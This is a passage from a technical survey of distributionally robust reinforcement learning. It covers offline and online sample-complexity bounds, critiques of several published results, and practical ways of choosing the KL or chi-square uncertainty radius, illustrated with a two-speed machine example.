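Suppose the operators nearly always ran the machine slowly, so that the log contains only 20 steps at fast speed. With a breakdown chance of 1% per step, there is an 82% chance that the log shows no breakdown at that speed. If so, the plug-in method recommends fast speed, which has the least data. As with a generative model, a wider ball does not help, because it only makes the policy more cautious at pairs that the log covers well.

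The usual remedy is to lower the score of each pair by a penalty that grows as the data get thinner. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, combine such a penalty with robust value iteration for KL balls. For tasks that end after H steps, their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each pair it computes the KL dual from the estimated probabilities, adds the reward, and subtracts

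b = min{ c (H/δ) √( L / (p̂ N) ), H }.

N is the number of times the pair occurs in the data at that step, p̂ is the smallest non-zero estimated probability of a next state, L is a logarithmic factor and c is a constant. A pair that never occurs gets the full penalty H, and the algorithm sets negative scores to zero.

The formula follows from the KL dual. With N samples, the average inside the dual's logarithm has a relative error of about 1/√(p̂N). The dual multiplies the logarithm by λ, and the best λ never exceeds H/δ because the dual is negative beyond that point. The penalty is the relative error multiplied by this bound on λ.

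This bound on λ is loose when the radius is small, which makes the penalty far too large. For ten-step episodes with δ = 0.05 and p̂ = 1%, and ignoring c and L, the penalty stays at its maximum until a pair has occurred about 40,000 times. With δ = 0.005, the pair must occur about four million times, even though a smaller ball makes the robust problem closer to the ordinary one.

The penalty also does not account for events that never appear in the log. If the breakdown chance is 0.01%, a log with 10,000 fast steps has a 37% chance of containing no breakdown. Then p̂ is 1 and, with H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 2. A single recorded breakdown would have raised it to the maximum of 10. Shi and Chi's theorem therefore requires enough episodes for every possible next state of every logged pair to appear in the log, which takes on the order of 1/(d p) episodes. Here d is the lowest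 positive probability with which the behaviour policy visits a pair at any step, and p is the smallest positive transition probability among those pairs.

Transitions from the same episode depend on each other, which complicates the statistical analysis. To address this, Shi and Chi split the logged data in half, use the counts in one half to decide how many transitions from each state to keep, and draw that many at random from the other half.

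### The coverage coefficient

How much data the method needs depends on how well the log covers the states that the robust policy would visit. Shi and Chi measure this with a coefficient C, the largest value over all steps, state-action pairs and models P in the uncertainty set of

min{ d*(s, a; P), 1/S } / d_b(s, a).

The numerator contains the probability that the optimal robust policy visits the state-action pair when the environment follows P. The denominator is the probability that the behaviour policy visits that pair under the nominal model. Pairs for which both are zero don't count.

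C is infinite if the optimal robust policy would visit, under at least one model in the set, a pair that the behaviour policy never visits. Pairs that the optimal robust policy never visits under any of these models have no effect on C, so the data need not cover every pair. If the data contain every pair equally often, as with a generative model, C is at most A.

Suppose the best robust policy for the machine is to run slow, but only 2% of the logged steps are slow. The policy runs slow all the time under every model, so the numerator reaches its cap of ½ and C is 25. If the operators never ran the machine slow, C is infinite, and a longer log of the same kind would not help.

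Robustness can raise C even if the operators already followed the best policy. For example, a machine that has only the fast speed, and that a crew repairs with a 20% chance of success per step, is broken 4.8% of the time in the long run. Under the worst model in a KL ball of radius 0.05, breakdowns become more likely and repairs less likely, and the machine is broken 39% of the time. The broken state therefore appears in the log about one-eighth as often as it occurs under the worst model.

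### How much logged data is enough

For discounted problems, the penalised algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best robust one from about

SC / ( p_min (1−γ)⁴ δ² ε² )

transitions, for small ε and up to logarithmic factors. Here p_min covers only the actions of the optimal robust policy. The radius enters as δ², not as δ, as some comparisons have it. Shi and Chi also prove two lower bounds:

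| KL radius | Transitions that any algorithm needs on the hardest problem |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1−γ | SC / ((1−γ)³ ε²) |
| Of the order of log(1/p_min) | SC / (p_min (1−γ)² δ² ε²) |

In the second case, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 10⁴ for γ = 0.99. The gap is much wider for small radii. With γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm's guarantee requires 10¹⁴ SC/ε² transitions, while the lower bound is 10⁶ SC/ε². Later proofs for the generative model removed the factor 1/δ², but a better analysis alone would not remove it here, because Shi and Chi's penalty contains 1/δ.

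For H-step episodes the upper bound is SCH⁵/(p_min δ² ε²).

A designer can use the log to estimate d_b and so bound C. Since the numerator never exceeds 1/S, C is at most 1/(S d), where d is now the lowest frequency of any pair. For the machine with 2% slow steps, this bound is again 25. If some pair is missing from the log, the bound is infinite, even though the robust policy might never visit that pair. Finding out whether it does requires knowing how the system reaches the pair, and that knowledge must come from outside the log.

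### Exploring only the nominal environment

A learner that interacts with the system can collect the data it lacks. In the standard model, interaction lasts K episodes of H steps each. Before each episode, the learner picks a policy, then runs it in the nominal environment and records the transitions. The regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy the learner ran. If regret grows as √K, the average gap shrinks as 1/√K, so for large K a policy drawn at random from those used has, on average, a robust value close to the best.

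Algorithms for live interaction usually add a bonus to the estimated values of state-action pairs with few samples, whereas a learner with only logged data would subtract a penalty. They differ because a live learner can try the actions it is uncertain about. If an overrated action turns out badly, the learner has gained data about it.

The bonus can only lead the learner to states that the nominal environment allows it to reach. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, call the resulting problem an information deficit. It is most extreme with total variation balls, which contain models that move to states the nominal model never reaches. If one of two actions in such a state is good and the other worthless, the robust value depends on choosing the good one, but the learner cannot find out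 which it is, however long it interacts with the nominal environment.

Lu and colleagues (2024) studied total variation sets and obtained an efficient algorithm by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. A closely related assumption is that there are fail states, such as the broken machine without repairs, which give zero reward and lead only to each other. The worst model in a total variation ball moves probability to the lowest-valued state, so under either assumption it moves probability to a state where decisions don't matter. He and colleagues prove that, with fail states, the worst model never makes a transition to any other state more likely than it is in the nominal model.

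This argument fails for KL and chi-square, which spread the extra probability over several poor states. If an action leads to states with values 0, 2 and 10 with probabilities 1%, 9% and 90%, the worst-case model in a KL ball of radius 0.256 raises the probability of the middle state from 9% to 31%. Decisions in that state may matter a lot, but the learner sees it less than a third as often as it would under the worst-case model.

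### One rare step

KL and chi-square balls contain only models that give zero probability to next states the nominal model excludes. A policy therefore can't reach any state under the worst-case model that it couldn't reach under the nominal one, but it may visit the same states at different frequencies.

Suppose one transition leads to a low-valued state with probability p in the nominal model and y in the worst-case model, and the learner must find the best action in that state. Measuring a difference Δ between the actions takes about 1/Δ² visits, hence 1/(pΔ²) episodes. In the worst case, a wrong choice loses yΔ per remaining step. Setting this loss equal to ε gives a number of episodes proportional to y²/p. The table compares this factor for a chi-square radius of 1 and a KL radius of 0.5, the radii used in the earlier table of worst-case breakdown chances.

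| Nominal chance p | y²/p, chi-square | y²/p, KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 16 |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 74 |
| 0.001% | 1.0 | 410 |

Under chi-square, the factor never exceeds 1 + σ, no matter how rare the state is. As p falls, the learner reaches the state less often, but the state also becomes less likely under the worst-case model, and the two effects cancel. Under KL, the worst-case chance of reaching the state falls only from 22.2% to 6.4% over these rows, so the number of episodes grows almost as fast as 1/p.

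### Rare steps in a row

The limit of 1 + σ applies to one transition, and the factors multiply when several rare transitions occur in a row. For example, suppose an episode of 110 steps begins with a series of fair coin flips. The first head takes the system to a safe state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the end. After 100 tails in a row, the learner has to press one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 in each of the nine remaining steps, and the other gives no reward.

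With a chi-square radius of 1, or a KL radius of about 0.69, the ball around a fair coin contains a coin that always lands tails. Tails always leads to a lower value, so every flip lands tails in the worst-case model. The robust value is therefore 9 for the right button and 0 for the wrong one. In the nominal environment, only one episode in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, reaches the buttons, so in practice no algorithm can learn which one to press, although every state is reachable. A smaller radius weakens the effect but does not remove it. With σ = 0.1 and a suitably biased coin, the factor per flip falls from 2 to 1.1, which is still about 14,000 over 100 flips.

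He and colleagues measure the difficulty by the supremal visitation ratio R. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state under the policy's worst model by the probability under the nominal model, and R is the largest of these ratios. R is 2¹⁰⁰ for the coin flips and 1 without model uncertainty.

Their algorithm, ORBIT, runs robust value iteration on the estimated model before every episode and adds a bonus to each pair. It doesn't need to know R, though for KL it does need p_min. Up to logarithmic factors, it finds a policy within ε of the best after about

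(1 + √σ)² R S³AH⁴ / ε²

episodes for chi-square, and (1 + H√S/(δ p_min))² R SAH²/ε² for KL. They also prove that regret must grow at least as √(RK) on some problem, for total variation, KL and chi-square alike, so the dependence on R and K is the best possible. One of their hard problems has R = 2^(2A) and regret of at least about 2^A √K. With ten actions, that is a factor of 1,000.

Replacing the radius with a fixed price λ removes p_min from the KL guarantee, but the bonus then contains exp(H/λ).

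R can overstate the difficulty, because it compares how often a policy reaches a state in the worst-case model only with how often the same policy reaches it in the nominal model. Suppose a gambler starts with 50 coins and stakes one per fair flip. The gambler has 10 left after 40 straight losses, which have probability 2⁻⁴⁰ in the nominal model and are certain in the worst-case model at σ = 1, so R is at least 2⁴⁰. But a learner who stakes 40 coins at once reaches the same balance half the time and can learn what to do there. This shortcut isn't available when reaching the state depends on coin flips that no action can influence.

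### Bounds that leave out the visitation ratio

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, state bounds that contain no such ratio. Their algorithm, RVI, keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every robust value and acts on the optimistic one. For KL, its bonus is essentially Shi and Chi's penalty with the sign reversed. The table shows how many transitions they state are needed to find a policy within ε of the best, omitting logarithmic factors.

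| Set | Enough for RVI | Necessary for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | H⁵(1+σ)SA/ε² | H⁵(1+σ)SA/ε² |
| KL | H⁵ exp(2H²) SA/(p_min δ² ε²) | H⁵SA/(p_min ε²) |

On these figures, RVI would be as good as possible for chi-square. For KL, the gap is enormous even in short tasks, since exp(2H²) is about 10¹³⁹⁰ at H = 40.

Both chi-square bounds fail when checked. For the coin-flip problem, which has 104 states and two actions, the upper bound with σ = 1 and ε = 1 implies that about 7 × 10¹² transitions, or 6 × 10¹⁰ episodes, are enough, although reaching the buttons even once takes about 10³⁰ episodes. The gap grows with the length of the chain, so changing constants or logarithmic factors cannot fix the bound. The proof starts from the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the next value, drops the pessimistic estimate, and then treats the remainder as noise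 that averages out. A correct proof has to track errors through the states visited under the worst-case model, and R enters when those visits are converted into visits under the nominal model.

Ghosh and colleagues' lower bound is too high when σ is near zero. The problem is then ordinary episodic learning, and they cite an algorithm for it, UCB-VI, with regret √(H³SAK). This amounts to H⁴SA/ε² transitions, H times fewer than their bound requires. The error is in the proof's count of episodes with a poor choice, which is a multiple of KSH although there are only K episodes. With the count corrected, the same construction gives about H³(1+σ)A/ε².

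For KL, the lower bound in the introduction contains 1/p_min, but the one in the theorem contains 1/((1−p_min)δ²), which barely depends on p_min when p_min is small. The table of rare steps above shows why a KL bound should still include a factor close to 1/p_min.

### Gambler's problem and Frozen Lake

Ghosh and colleagues tested RVI on two small problems. In the Gambler's problem, a player bets on flips of a biased coin and wins by reaching a target balance before going broke or running out of flips. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid where it may slide in an unintended direction. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing if it falls into a hole. They used horizons of 40 and 80 steps, averaged 10 runs, and compared RVI with ORBIT and the non-robust UCB-VI.

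RVI had lower regret than UCB-VI in every configuration, for both chi-square and KL, and the gap widened when the horizon doubled from 40 to 80. It also needed fewer episodes than either competitor to reach a given accuracy, with the largest advantage when the target was coarse (large ε).

He and colleagues also tested policies on Frozen Lake, changing the environment after training. ORBIT's policies beat the non-robust ones at most levels of change. In a smaller problem with five states, five actions and three steps, the non-robust policy did better under small perturbations, but all the robust policies beat it once the perturbation passed 0.6. They also built a six-state problem with total variation uncertainty in which R can be set to any value above 3. The policy learned from a fixed number of episodes fell further behind the best one as R grew, which the theory predicts.

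The Gambler's problem and Frozen Lake are weak tests of hard exploration. Their worst outcomes, bankruptcy and falling into a hole, are fail states, so the learner has nothing to find out there. It can reach most of the other states by choosing its stakes or its route. RVI can therefore succeed on these problems and still fail on the coin flips. Its success shows that smaller bonuses can help where exploration is easy.

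### General function approximation

The bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they do not cover continuous systems. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, preprint, December 2025) replaces the table of values with a class F of candidate functions, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent. A second class, G, supplies the dual variables.

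After each episode, the algorithm keeps the functions in F that nearly satisfy the robust Bellman equation on the data so far. It then picks the kept function that promises the highest value from the starting state, and acts on it in the next episode. To judge a function from single transitions, it uses a form of the KL dual with two variables:

worst case = max over λ > 0 and ν of ν − λδ − λ E_p[ exp((ν − V)/λ − 1) ].

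Optimizing over ν recovers the usual logarithmic dual. If ν is kept as a separate variable, the dual objective is linear in the nominal distribution, so one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the objective for any fixed λ and ν. This removes the reason robust Q-learning needs batches.

The stated number of transitions for chi-square is about

H⁵(1+√σ)² d log(|F||G|) / ε²,

where d is the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. Roughly, d is the length of the longest sequence of state-action distributions in which each one can expose an error in some candidate function that the earlier ones could not. S and A do not appear. For KL, δ² replaces (1+√σ)².

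The coin-flip example also contradicts the chi-square bound. The example is tabular, and Ghosh and colleagues put both d and the logarithm at about SA for tabular problems. The bound therefore grows polynomially with the length of the chain, while the number of samples needed doubles with every flip. The dimension d counts the errors that data from the nominal environment can expose, and a wrong value at the buttons never shows up in such data. The KL bound has a more obvious defect, because it falls to zero with δ even though learning in an ordinary environment takes samples. Fitting the dual variables during exploration may still be useful, but its guarantee needs a coverage condition that Ghosh and colleagues set out to avoid.

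### Which assumptions can be checked

The paper assumes that F is complete, meaning that the robust Bellman update of any function in F is also in F. Nobody can verify this directly, because the update depends on the unknown nominal model. A designer can look for failures by computing the updates of a few candidate functions from data and fitting them both within F and with a much larger network. If the larger network has clearly lower error on fresh data, F is not complete. Otherwise, F may still be incomplete, because the test covers only the chosen functions and the states in the data.

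The same comparison works for the second assumption, that G contains nearly optimal dual variables for every function in F and every policy. A third assumption bounds the dual loss, but for KL the bound can be too large to be useful in practice. With values up to 40 and λ = 1, the exponential can reach about 2 × 10¹⁷.

The visitation ratio matters more, and a designer can check whether it is a problem after learning. The estimated model and the final policy determine a worst-case model. The designer can simulate the policy in that model and compare how often it visits each state with the number of real samples from that state. After a million episodes of the coin-flip problem, the longest run of tails will be about 20, and the state at the end of that run will have only a handful of samples. In the estimated worst case, the policy passes through that state in nearly every episode. This mismatch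 is a clear sign that little data supports the computed robust value. The test cannot reveal next states that never occurred, a limit that also applies to logged data.

If the nominal environment is a simulator, the designer can often collect data directly from the states identified in the comparison, because many simulators can start an episode from any state. Physical systems rarely allow this, so a learner on one can usually get data from rare states only by waiting to reach them or by steering towards them.

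## Choosing the radius: reward protected and reward given up

A robust policy comes with one guarantee. If the deployment model P (the transition probabilities of the environment where the policy will actually run) lies in the uncertainty set U, then

V(s; π, P) ≥ min over P′ in U of V(s; π, P′), for every starting state s.

The right-hand side is the policy's robust value. The same model can be the worst case from every starting state, so the designer doesn't have to trade off one starting state against another. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020), a study of when to move hospital patients into intensive care, uses this property for factor sets, and rectangular sets have it too.

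The guarantee covers average reward, so a single run can still go badly. The robust policy also may not be the best one for the real environment. Suppose the machine's true breakdown chance at fast speed is 2%, well inside a KL ball of radius 0.05. The robust policy runs slow and earns the guaranteed 8, but running fast would have earned 8.47.

The guarantee doesn't apply outside U, even if the real environment differs from the simulator only slightly. A slow machine never breaks in the simulator, so no KL or chi-square ball around the simulator contains a model in which one does. If a slow machine really has a 0.5% chance of breaking per step, running slowly earns 7.66, less than its robust value of 8.

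### What an ordinary policy can lose

Panaganti and Kalathil prove that the worst-case value of an ordinary optimal policy can fall below the best robust value by an amount proportional to 1/(1−γ), which is the largest possible order of magnitude for the loss.

The proof uses two states, 0 and 1, and two deterministic models. The agent starts in state 0 and can move left or right. In state 0, moving left gives no reward and moving right gives a reward of −1 and leads to state 1. In the nominal model, moving right in state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In the other model, it gives a reward of 1 but returns the agent to state 0, where moving right gives −1 again. The ordinary policy always moves right, which with γ = 0.99 is worth 98 in the nominal model and −0.50 in the other. The robust policy stays left and earns 0 in both.

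The worst-case gap is therefore only 0.50, and it grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ) with a constant of about 1/200. The robust policy avoids this loss but gives up 98 if the nominal model is right, so the example is a weak argument for robustness. It also does not apply directly to KL or chi-square sets, because such a ball around a deterministic transition excludes the second model.

A similar gap does exist for both balls. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 per step forever with probability 90% and otherwise leads to a dead end, while a safe action gives 0.8 per step forever. An ordinary planner chooses the risky action. A chi-square radius of 1, or a KL radius of 0.31, allows the chance of the dead end to rise to 40%. With γ = 0.99, this lowers the risky action's value from 89.1 to 59.4, while the safe action's value stays at 79.2. Choosing the safe action protects 19.8 in the worst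 case and gives up 9.9 in the nominal one. Both amounts grow as 1/(1−γ), so they are larger for longer horizons.

### The radius at which the machine slows down

The robust policy switches from fast to slow when the ball is large enough to include a breakdown chance of 2.78%, where the two speeds are equally good. This happens at a KL radius of 0.0108 or a chi-square radius of 0.032. Converting the KL radius with the small-change rule σ = 2δ gives a chi-square radius of 0.0215. That ball only includes breakdown chances up to 2.46%, so the policy stays fast.

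| True breakdown chance | Always fast | Always slow | Gain from running slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 1% (nominal) | 9.17 | 8 | −1.17 |
| 2% | 8.47 | 8 | −0.47 |
| 5% | 6.90 | 8 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 8 | 2.74 |

Every radius beyond the switch gives the same policy and the same table, so raising the KL radius from 0.011 to 0.5 doesn't change how much reward is protected or given up. For this machine, the designer only has to decide whether a breakdown chance above 2.78% is plausible enough to prepare for. If the true chance is either 1% or 5%, running slow earns more reward on average when the probability that it is 5% exceeds 52%.

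Minimax regret is another way to choose a policy. The regret of a policy in a given environment is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for that environment. Over breakdown chances from 0 to 5%, slow running has a regret of at most 2 and fast running at most 1.10. A designer who minimizes the largest regret therefore runs the machine fast, whereas the robust objective over the same set leads to slow running.

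### Improving on a policy already in use

Operators often have a working policy and will replace it only with one that is sure to do at least as well. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that the robust value is poorly suited to this choice, because the usual test compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case, and the two may come from different models.

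In their example, the old policy makes a mistake in a state with known transitions and acts correctly in a state with uncertain ones. The optimal policy corrects the mistake, and its return is higher by 1 in every model of the set. Across the set, the old policy's returns range from −10 to 10 and the optimal policy's from −9 to 11. The test rejects the improvement because it compares the optimal policy's lowest return, −9, with the old policy's highest, 10.

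They instead maximise the new policy's smallest gain in return over the old policy across the models in the set, evaluating both policies under the same model. This problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, so they approximate it. The approximation treats the transitions under the old policy's actions as exactly known, because the log usually contains many of them. When data were scarce, it improved on the old policy more than the usual method did in tests on a grid problem and on buying and selling stored energy.

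Under the exact criterion, the machine's operators keep whichever speed they already use. The uncertainty set includes breakdown chances of both 1% and 5%, so neither the other speed nor any mixture of the two beats the current one under every model in the set.

### Error that shrinks and error that doesn't

The radius is meant to cover both estimation error and simulator error, which call for different sizes because only estimation error shrinks as data accumulate.

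For estimation error, statistics supplies a formula. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, use a KL radius of

δ = F⁻¹(ω) / (2N),

where N is the number of observations, ω is the confidence level and F⁻¹(ω) is the matching quantile of a chi-squared distribution. (This is a standard distribution in statistics, whose degrees of freedom here are the number of possible next states minus one. It isn't the chi-square ball.) For large N, the ball then contains the true distribution with probability close to ω. With two next states and 95% confidence, the quantile is 3.84. If 1% of the trials at fast speed end in a breakdown, the machine's numbers are:

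| Trials | KL radius | Highest breakdown chance in the ball | Robust value of fast | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0192 | 3.5% | 7.60 | slow |
| 200 | 0.0096 | 2.7% | 8.07 | fast |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 1.7% | 8.69 | fast |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1.2% | 9.02 | fast |

After about 180 trials the evidence is good enough to run the machine fast. The caution was temporary, and more data removed it.

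The formula fails for events that haven't yet occurred. The 37% of 100-trial samples without a breakdown give a ball that excludes the true model, so coverage is at most 63%, not 95%. Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence corrects this. The set of all q with KL(p̂‖q) ≤ δ, where p̂ is the observed distribution, is called a likelihood region. It contains exactly the models whose likelihood is within a fixed factor of the best-fitting model's. After 100 trials without a breakdown, the region still includes breakdown probabilities up to 1.9%.

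Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a set with this order of arguments for logged data. They limit the average divergence over the whole log rather than the divergence at each state-action pair. For finite problems, they prove that the set contains the true model with high probability when the radius is about D/N times a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of transitions and D is the number of distinct state-action pairs among them. Their formula for continuous states also contains D/N. In a continuous log almost no pair occurs twice, so D is close to N and the radius does not shrink as the log grows. The theorem also assumes many observations of every pair in the log, which continuous data do not provide.

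The method of Petrik and colleagues is valid at any sample size but much looser. It limits the L1 distance at every state-action pair simultaneously. With 1,000 trials per pair, two states, two actions and 95% confidence, the L1 radius is 0.107, so the breakdown chance at fast speed could be as high as 6.4%, compared with 1.7% for the KL ball. Part of the difference comes from covering every pair at once, but the L1 bound also does not account for the small sampling errors in the frequencies of rare events.

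### Why the sample bounds hold the radius fixed

The bounds on the data needed for robust learning take σ or δ as given. They measure how quickly a learner approaches the best robust policy for one uncertainty set, and shrinking the radius as the data came in would change the target. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, distinguishes this problem from the one in the table of trials, where the goal is to do well in the true environment that produced the data and the uncertainty set exists only because the data are finite.

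For that second problem, Ramani proves that the robust policy approaches the ordinary optimum as the sample grows and the radius shrinks at a suitable rate. At finite sample sizes, the computed robust value bounds the policy's true performance with high probability. The result covers a wide family of distances, including KL and chi-square. A planner that treats the estimate as exact has no such guarantee. Ramani gives an example in which, for any confidence level above a threshold, its forecast is too optimistic more often than that level allows, at every sample size.

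If a policy runs in a different environment from the one that produced its training samples, its loss comes from both statistical error, which typically vanishes with more data, and the mismatch between the environments. When a simulator can produce millions of samples, the mismatch accounts for nearly all of the loss.

Only observations of the real system can show how large that mismatch is. If the real machine broke down in 10 of 200 fast steps, the KL divergence of that 5% rate from the simulator's 1% is 0.041. It makes sense to correct the simulator at that speed. The measured divergence is more useful as a guide to the radius for state-action pairs that nobody has tested on the real system, though the simulator may be worse there.

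Panaganti and Kalathil note that the radius can also depend on the state-action pair, so a designer could use a larger one for the operating conditions where the simulator is least reliable. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a related idea on investment choices, using a model that learns to set a wider radius in volatile markets. The model did slightly better than a fixed radius in periods of falling prices, but each period had only 129 observations, and the investment problem is not a sequential control problem.

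### How much confidence is worth having

Analysts conventionally set ω to 90%, 95% or 99%. Blesch and Eisenhauer instead asked which ω leads to good decisions. They tested this on the bus engine replacement problem from John Rust's 1987 study. Each month, a manager either maintains a bus, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or replaces the engine. How far the bus will travel is uncertain.

One bus study used 4,292 monthly records from 37 buses, an average of about 55 for each of 78 mileage levels. With this much data, a 95% confidence level corresponds to a KL radius of 0.054. At this radius, the chance that a bus covers 10,000 miles or more in a month rises from 1.2% to 2.5% in the worst case. In that case, the ordinary policy did about 14% worse than its forecast.

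A robust policy may not look cautious. Here it replaced engines later than the ordinary policy did. At 75,000 miles, the ordinary policy chose maintenance rather than replacement 25% of the time, and the robust policy did so 43% of the time. The maintenance cost depends on the mileage at the start of the month, so expecting heavy use makes it more attractive to keep the old engine for another month.

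The robust policies did better than the ordinary one only when the real environment differed enough from the estimate. The policy with ω = 0.5 did better when the true model was the worst case for a confidence level above about 0.2, and the policy with ω = 0.95 did better when that level was above about 0.5.

Blesch and Eisenhauer then considered how to choose ω before seeing any data. They placed a grid over the possible mileage distributions, drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each distribution on the grid, computed policies for eleven values of ω, and simulated each policy's performance under the distribution that produced its sample.

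| Criterion | Best ω | Corresponding KL radius |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case performance | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Highest average, all distributions equally likely | 0 | 0 |

Even a designer who cares only about the worst case should choose a level far below 95%. With a large ball, the policy is optimized against so many distributions that it performs worse under the ones that actually occur. The best radius ranges from zero to moderate, depending on what the designer wants. The experiment covers only estimation error, since every sample came from the same distribution as the test, so it doesn't justify a small radius for a simulator with wrong physics.

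Another rule in the literature needs no confidence level. The designer sets a target reward and looks for the policy that meets it in the worst case over the largest possible ball. A manager may find it easier to name an acceptable reward than a divergence. For the machine, a target of 8.5 leads to running fast, which meets the target up to a KL radius of 0.0036, or breakdown chances up to 1.96%. Any target of 8 or less leads to running slowly.

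### When a little robustness is nearly free

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found that in one-step decisions, a small amount of robustness reduces the variance of the reward on new data by almost an order of magnitude more than it reduces the mean. They used a penalty on divergence instead of a fixed radius, and estimated the mean and variance by the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement.

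In their portfolio example, with 50 months of returns on 10 assets, one robustness setting cut the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, the best setting raised the average log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. Robustness does not always raise the average. In the portfolio example every amount of robustness lowered it, so a designer who tunes for the average alone would choose none. The conventional confidence levels gave very conservative portfolios.

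The average reward has zero slope at the decision that maximizes it, so a small step away lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the step, while the variance changes in proportion to the step itself. This reasoning requires a reward that is smooth and strictly concave in the decision, and a decision that can change by small steps.

Suppose a machine has a dial that can be set to any u from 0 to 1. At each step it earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.2u and breaks down with probability 0.02u². With γ = 0.9, the ordinary optimum is u = 0.64, which has a value of 8.64. The next table shows the best settings under two small chi-square radii.

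| Chi-square radius | Best setting | Nominal breakdown chance | Nominal value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.83% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.60% | 0.16% |
| 0.004 | 0.45 | 0.40% | 0.67% |

The larger radius roughly doubles the reduction in the breakdown chance and quadruples the cost.

The machine with two speeds doesn't follow this pattern. Below a KL radius of 0.0108 its policy doesn't change, so robustness neither protects reward nor gives any up. At 0.0108 the nominal value drops by 13% all at once, and the standard deviation of the total discounted reward falls from 1.85 to zero. Every problem with finitely many states and actions behaves like this when the optimal policy is deterministic, because the policy can change only in jumps. In a large problem, different states switch at different radii, which may smooth the overall curve, but the one-step result doesn't guarantee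 this, and each switch must still protect enough reward to justify what it gives up. Continuous control, such as setting the torque on a robot's joint, comes closer to a policy that changes gradually with the radius.

### Sweeps over changed environments

The practical method is to train a policy at each of several radii, test them all in altered environments, and keep the best. The result depends heavily on the choice of tests.

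Panaganti and Kalathil trained on the Gambler's problem with a 60% chance of heads and a chi-square radius of 0.2, which allows that chance to fall to 38%. They then tested the ordinary and robust policies in 1,000 games at each of several lower chances of heads. The ordinary policy's success rate fell sharply, and the robust policy's was consistently higher.

They also trained on Frozen Lake with a chi-square radius of 0.35 and a 40% chance of moving in the intended direction. In testing, they lowered that chance to 20% and replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. The robust policy again did better throughout. However, the guarantee doesn't cover this result. The agent never slips backwards in the training environment, but a random action can take it backwards, so the test environments lie outside the chi-square ball at every radius.

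Their only full sweep used total variation. They tried sixteen radii from 0.1 to 1.6 on Frozen Lake and found that 1.2 won most often. Total variation distance, as they define it, cannot exceed 1, so the radii from 1 to 1.6 should all give the same uncertainty set. Either the code measured distance on another scale, such as L1, whose maximum is 2, or the differences among the largest radii were noise. They also selected the radius on the same kind of games they used to judge it, so a fair estimate would need a new set of altered environments.

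A sweep can also show that robustness improves the worst case only slightly. In Goyal and Grand-Clément's worn-machine problem, the sets limit the absolute change in each probability. The s-rectangular policy's worst-case gain was small even at the largest limit, 0.09, and fell to 0.53 points out of 100 at 0.07 and to 0.16 at 0.05.

### Growing the radius during training

With neural networks, a large radius can also make training fail, because the early value estimates are pessimistic for every action and give little basis for choosing between them. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) therefore begins with a small KL radius and raises it as the policy improves.

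Their method uses the KL dual variable λ to adjust the radius δ. As δ rises, a policy's robust value falls at a rate equal to the expected discounted sum of λ over the states and actions the policy visits in the worst-case model. For the fast machine at δ = 0.05, λ is 3.81 and the rate is about 23, so raising the radius by 0.001 lowers the value by about 0.023. After each round of training, the algorithm moves δ towards the designer's target and also reduces it in proportion to this rate. The two adjustments balance at a δ below the target, so the final policy may be trained for a smaller ball than the designer asked for.

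They tested the idea on four simulated robots with three learning algorithms, changing the actions, observations or physics. The table gives average returns over five training runs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, when each physical parameter varied by up to 10%.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Fixed large radius | Linear schedule | Self-paced radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
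| HalfCheetah | 1,468 | 1,517 | 1,167 | 2,339 |
| Walker2d | 1,625 | 477 | 896 | 2,015 |
| Humanoid | 133 | 132 | 147 | 216 |
| Hopper | 1,083 | 529 | 894 | 1,280 |

On two robots, a fixed large radius gave policies far worse than ordinary ones, even though the physics had changed. The self-paced radius gave the best average on all four robots, though the confidence intervals are wide. It also did best in nearly all the other PPO tests.

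It is unclear how much of the gain comes from robustness. On Walker2d, the lead over ordinary PPO shrank from 390 points to 25 when the physical changes grew from 10% to 50%, which looks more like better training than protection against mismatch. The simulated physics is also deterministic, as with the robust soft actor-critic, so the radius can matter only through approximations in the learned dual variable or in the estimate of the next-state average. The experiment supports using gradual schedules in training, but not treating any particular radius as a measure of protection.

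### Averaging over environments

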